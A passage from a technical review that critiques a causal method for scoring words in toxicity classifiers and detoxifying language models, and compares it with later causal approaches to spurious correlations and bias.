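The proof uses a very simple toxicity estimate. Let a(w) be the share of sentences containing w that have a toxic label. The estimate for a sentence is the highest a(w) of any word in it. Let c be the rest of the sentence once w is removed, let A(c) be the estimate for c, and let w′ be the replacement. There are two assumptions:

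1. The replacement scores lower than the rest of the sentence: a(w′) < A(c).
2. Whenever a sentence containing a spurious word is toxic, some other word in it scores higher than the spurious word.

Let p stand for a(w), so that a share p of the sentences containing the word are toxic and 1 − p are harmless. In the toxic ones, another word already sets the maximum, so replacing w changes nothing. In the harmless ones, w may set the maximum, and replacing it can lower the estimate by at most p. Averaging over both kinds gives

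ATE(w) ≤ p × 0 + (1 − p) × p = p(1 − p) ≤ 0.25

because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 sentences containing "gay" are toxic, and that each of the 40 also contains an insult that scores 0.9. Replacing "gay" leaves those sentences at 0.9. If the highest-scoring other word in each of the 60 harmless sentences scores 0.1, as do the replacements at most, the estimate there falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The ATE is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, less than half the co-occurrence score of 0.4.

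The proof in the appendix considers two cases, depending on whether the replacement scores higher than the rest of the sentence. The first assumption rules out a higher score, so the proof uses only the other case. But the theorem doesn't need this assumption. A higher-scoring replacement raises the estimate for the new sentence, which makes the measured effect smaller, so the upper limit still holds.

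The second assumption matters much more. It can fail for implicit abuse, where the name of the group may be the highest-scoring word in a toxic sentence. It can also hold for a real insult that people only use alongside worse ones. So a score below 0.25 doesn't prove that a word is harmless.

The maximum rule is also essential, because it makes a sentence's score depend only on its highest-scoring word. If the estimate added up word scores instead, replacing w with w′ would change every sentence's score by a(w) − a(w′), whether or not the sentence was toxic. A word with a co-occurrence score of 0.6 and replacements that score 0.1 would then have an ATE of 0.5.

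The theorem also doesn't cover CFL as Madhavan and colleagues built it, because HateBERT doesn't take the maximum of co-occurrence scores. A neural classifier could in principle give every sentence containing "gay" a score of 1 and every other sentence 0, which would make the ATE of "gay" 1.

### Predictions and ATE scores for seven classifiers

Madhavan and Wadhawan also tested the idea on real data. They trained seven classifiers on a dataset of hateful comments and compared each one's prediction for an identity word with the word's ATE, calculated using the same classifier. Each cell shows the prediction first and then the ATE:

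| Classifier | African | Black | Female | Gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.201, 0.099 | 0.300, 0.108 | 0.270, 0.167 | 0.470, 0.167 |
| Support vector machine | 0.282, 0.062 | 0.282, 0.052 | 0.301, 0.082 | 0.371, 0.154 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.225, 0.052 | 0.335, 0.071 | 0.225, 0.000 | 0.653, 0.204 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.460, 0.002 | 0.510, 0.047 | 0.444, 0.004 | 0.657, 0.107 |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 0.000, 0.003 | 0.000, 0.059 | 0.000, 0.024 | 1.000, 0.197 |
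| Neural network, 2 layers | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.096 | 0.002, 0.000 | 1.000, 0.217 |
| Neural network, 3 layers | 0.000, 0.160 | 0.000, 0.097 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.993, 0.165 |

Every ATE is below 0.25, and the ATE is lower than the prediction in 20 of the 28 cells. It is higher in six, all for neural networks that predicted 0.000. Madhavan and Wadhawan suggest that the networks may have overfitted on a second dataset, where their predictions were also close to 0 or 1.

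The comparison overstates the ATE's advantage, because it sets a difference between scores against a raw score. Any classifier has some default score for a text it has no information about, and subtraction removes that default whether or not the classifier is biased. Gradient boosting gave "African", "female" and "Hispanic" the same prediction, 0.225, and on the second dataset it gave all five identity words 0.269. These are probably default scores. If so, the drop from 0.225 to 0.000 for "female" removed no bias, because the word hadn't affected the classifier's score. The results for "gay" are better evidence, since most of the classifiers scored that word well above the others.

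### What the word score inherits from the classifier

The main weakness of the method is easiest to see by splitting the classifier's score into two parts. Let g(s) be the true toxicity of a sentence, by whatever standard the researchers have chosen, and let e(s) be the classifier's error, so that f(s) = g(s) + e(s). Replacing a word then changes the score by

f(s) − f(s′) = [g(s) − g(s′)] + [e(s) − e(s′)]

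Averaging over sentences and replacements gives

measured ATE = true effect of the word + effect of the word on the classifier's error

If a classifier scores every tweet in a certain dialect 0.2 too high, the error cancels because it is the same before and after the word is replaced. But an error caused by the word itself stays in the result. If the classifier adds 0.3 to any text containing "gay", the word will have an estimated ATE of 0.3 even if its true effect is zero, and a larger corpus won't change that.

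CFL therefore removes the effect of co-occurrence in the corpus, but not the bias that the classifier learned from co-occurrence in its own training data. For example, with the ordinary classifier that Garg and colleagues trained, replacing "gay" with "straight" in "Some people are gay" would give "gay" an effect of 0.96, larger than the effect of "stupid" in Madhavan and colleagues' example.

The table of seven classifiers also supports this criticism. The true effect of a word can't depend on the classifier used to measure it, but the ATE of "African" ranged from 0.000 to 0.160 and that of "female" from 0.000 to 0.167.

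A low ATE can also hide a large bias. An abusive sentence may score close to 1 even without the identity word, so adding the word can barely raise the score. Suppose the word raises a classifier's score by 0.5 in harmless sentences but only 0.02 in abusive ones, and 80% of the corpus's sentences about the group are abusive. The word's ATE is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116, about the same as the score for "women". The example with the gender word has this problem because "stupid" already brings the score close to 1, so "Gender1 people are kind" would have been a better test.

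Balkır and colleagues found a real case of this. They calculated two measures on openly hateful sentences. Necessity is how often the classifier changes its verdict when someone replaces the identity word, which is close to what CFL measures. Sufficiency is how often the verdict stays the same when someone keeps the identity word but replaces other words with harmless text. For one hate speech classifier, necessity was similar for "women" (0.82) and "Muslims" (0.89), even though the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of neutral or positive sentences about women and 78% of those about Muslims. Sufficiency differed much more, at 0.29 for "women" and 0.81 for "Muslims".

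Both papers on causal ATE acknowledge that relying on outside classifiers "can itself beat the purpose of fairness", because these classifiers overestimate toxicity in texts about protected groups. They argue that the causal method mostly solves this problem, but the decomposition gives no reason to expect that it will.

### How well CFL detoxifies

Madhavan and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on the 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 completions each, and scored the results with Perspective. Their main figures are for the prompt and continuation together. They also report figures for the continuation alone, which is what Gehman and colleagues' original metric measures. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic result in 25:

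| Prompts | Text scored | OPT | OPT with CFL | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with CFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | Prompt and continuation | 0.237 | 0.120 | 0.179 | 0.108 |
| Non-toxic | Continuation only | 0.327 | 0.199 | 0.269 | 0.191 |
| Toxic | Prompt and continuation | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| Toxic | Continuation only | 0.770 | 0.717 | 0.749 | 0.757 |

CFL halved OPT's main figure on non-toxic prompts but didn't change it on toxic ones. The lack of change is partly due to scoring the prompt together with the continuation, since a toxic prompt can push the whole text above the threshold whatever the model adds. When only the continuations were scored, CFL helped OPT slightly on toxic prompts but didn't help GPT-2.

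The paper describes these results as state of the art, but the comparison with other methods is weak. Madhavan and colleagues point out that the figures for the other methods come from different subsets of the prompts. They compare CFL's 0.108 on non-toxic prompts with 0.23 for further training on non-toxic text and 0.17 for PPLM. The last two figures match those Gehman and colleagues obtained from continuations alone. Measured on continuations alone, GPT-2 with CFL scores 0.191, which is worse than PPLM, although PPLM was scored on only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it an advantage. The starting scores also differ. Further training cut Gehman and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 by about half, while CFL cut the corresponding figure by 29%.

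To check for harm to particular groups, Madhavan and colleagues measured loss gaps on BOLD, a dataset for testing bias related to gender, race and religion. CFL's gaps were smaller than those of the comparable models from Welbl and colleagues, which is promising for coverage. But CFL changed the toxicity scores less than Welbl and colleagues' stricter filters did, and a milder intervention would normally do less damage. A fairer test would compare methods that reduce toxicity by the same amount. A model with small loss gaps could also have nearly stopped mentioning a group.

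No human raters evaluated CFL. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that methods tuned on automatic metrics may do less well with human raters, and leave such ratings to future work. The evidence that toxicity actually fell therefore depends on how independent Perspective is of HateBERT.

The researchers used HateBERT to score the words and choose the training settings, and used Perspective only to score the finished models. This separation avoids the most direct kind of circular evaluation, because an improvement on Perspective was not guaranteed. A minor link remains, since some of the sentences and prompts came from Jigsaw's comments and Jigsaw develops Perspective.

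A shared bias is a bigger concern. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers on three datasets labeled for either hate or abuse. Five of the six flagged between 78% and 96% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims. If one classifier flags 78% of these sentences and another flags 82%, they must both wrongly flag at least 60% of the same sentences. The test did not include HateBERT or Perspective, but it suggests that classifiers with different training data can easily make the same mistakes.

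If HateBERT and Perspective share such a bias, CFL could lower both scores by making a model mention certain groups less often. The toxicity figures combine all continuations, so they can't rule this out. After CFL, 1.5% of OPT's continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5, and at such a low rate many of the flags could be false positives.

### Using human labels to find spurious words

Another way to estimate a word's effect is to compare the labels people gave to real sentences. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) matches each sentence containing a word with the most similar context that lacks it. For example, it matches "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. If the labels usually differ between matches, the word probably affects the label. The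 method uses BERT to find similar contexts, but it doesn't use a classifier's toxicity scores.

Good matches are hard to find, so Wang and Culotta trained a small model to predict whether a word is genuine or spurious from its treatment effect, the quality of its matches and other features. Two people labelled a few hundred words to train it. The model's AUC was 0.82 for words from Wikipedia comments and 0.69 for words from tweets, and results were worse with the treatment effect alone. Removing the words most likely to be spurious raised the toxicity classifier's accuracy by up to 20% for comments and 30% for tweets on the sentences where those words had misled it. The method still depends on human judgement, but others can see and dispute the judgement about each word.

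Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, keep the classifier but correct it with labels. They call an effect calculated only from a trained classifier's scores, as in CFL, the direct estimate. It is biased if the word tends to appear in particular contexts, because the classifier may credit the word with the effect of the context. Their correction is

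corrected effect = direct estimate + average of [ weight × (human label − classifier's score) ]

The weight is positive for texts that contain the word and negative for the others. It is largest in magnitude where the word's presence or absence is unusual for the context. Like prediction-powered inference, the formula uses human labels to estimate the classifier's error.

The correction was tested by adding an artificial word to real comments and setting the word's true effect on the labels. When the true effect was 50 percentage points and the word was almost completely tied to its context, the direct estimate from a BERT classifier was off by 20.4 points on average and the corrected estimate by 1.4. When the effect was 10 points and the tie was weaker, the errors were 1.1 and 0.9 points. The correction therefore matters most for words that rarely appear outside a certain kind of text, which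 can include the names of groups that people often attack.

The correction removes the classifier's error relative to the labels, but not any bias in the labels themselves. On Civil Comments, Bansal and Sharma estimated that "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label by 22.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for "racist", 12.9 for "black", 9.9 for "white" and 0.1 for "guys". They suggest that the high figures for "gay" and "black" may reflect annotator bias. Some of the effect of "gay" could be real, since people also use the word as an insult. Separating the real effect from annotator bias would take new labels, preferably from people who know how gay people use the word.

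### Later causal methods

More recent work has moved from words to broader properties of a text and to the internals of the model. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how a property such as sentiment affects a reward model's score, using a language model to rewrite each answer with that property changed. Rewrites usually change other things as well, so Reber and colleagues rewrite twice and compare the two rewritten texts instead of a rewrite and an original. They present the result as the reward model's sensitivity to the property, not as the property's effect on real quality. CFL's word scores would be easier to defend if researchers read them in the same way, as measures of how HateBERT responds to a word.

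CFL's first author is also a joint first author of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which trains reward models to respond to qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and to ignore features such as length. A large language model lists the relevant qualities and writes better and worse versions of each answer. Average accuracy on a benchmark for reward models rose by up to 5.4%. The method doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it relies on the language model to identify the qualities that matter. If that model treated standard English as a mark of clarity, the reward model could learn to penalise dialect.

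*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) applies causal training to a toxicity classifier. The researchers selected comments so that mentions of women and toxicity always went together in one part of the training data and were unrelated in another. They then trained the classifier so that its internal representations of the two were independent in the second part. When the association disappeared, the classifier's accuracy dropped less than a standard method's. This approach targets the classifier's learned bias, which CFL leaves in place, but it needs comments with trusted labels for both toxicity and group.

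*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to CFL as a detoxification method. It looks for attention heads whose activity is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. It estimates this from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with similar meanings, many of them written by a language model, and then shifts the activity of the selected heads while the model being detoxified generates text. With Llama 3 8B on one dataset, this lowered the average Detoxify score from 0.250 to 0.183. Choosing heads by how accurately they predict toxicity instead lowered it to 0.208.

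Wang and colleagues also collected human ratings, which CFL lacked. Two people rated a sample of 60 texts without knowing which method had produced each one. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the original model, 0.203 with the non-causal choice of heads and 0.184 with the causal one. Detoxify's scores give the same order, but the two methods differ by about one toxic text in 60. The study doesn't compare groups, so it can't show whether a causal choice of heads makes detoxification fairer.

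*Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) tries to avoid using a fixed toxicity score. Its method learns which feature of a text a treatment changes, given the context. In one test, the treatment made comments less toxic in moderated support groups but more toxic in heated discussions, and the learned score tracked both changes. A single toxicity classifier could measure the same changes, but only if its errors didn't differ between the two settings. With the learned score, researchers don't have to choose the outcome in advance, but they still have to work out what the score has detected. In this test, they compared it with toxicity labels.
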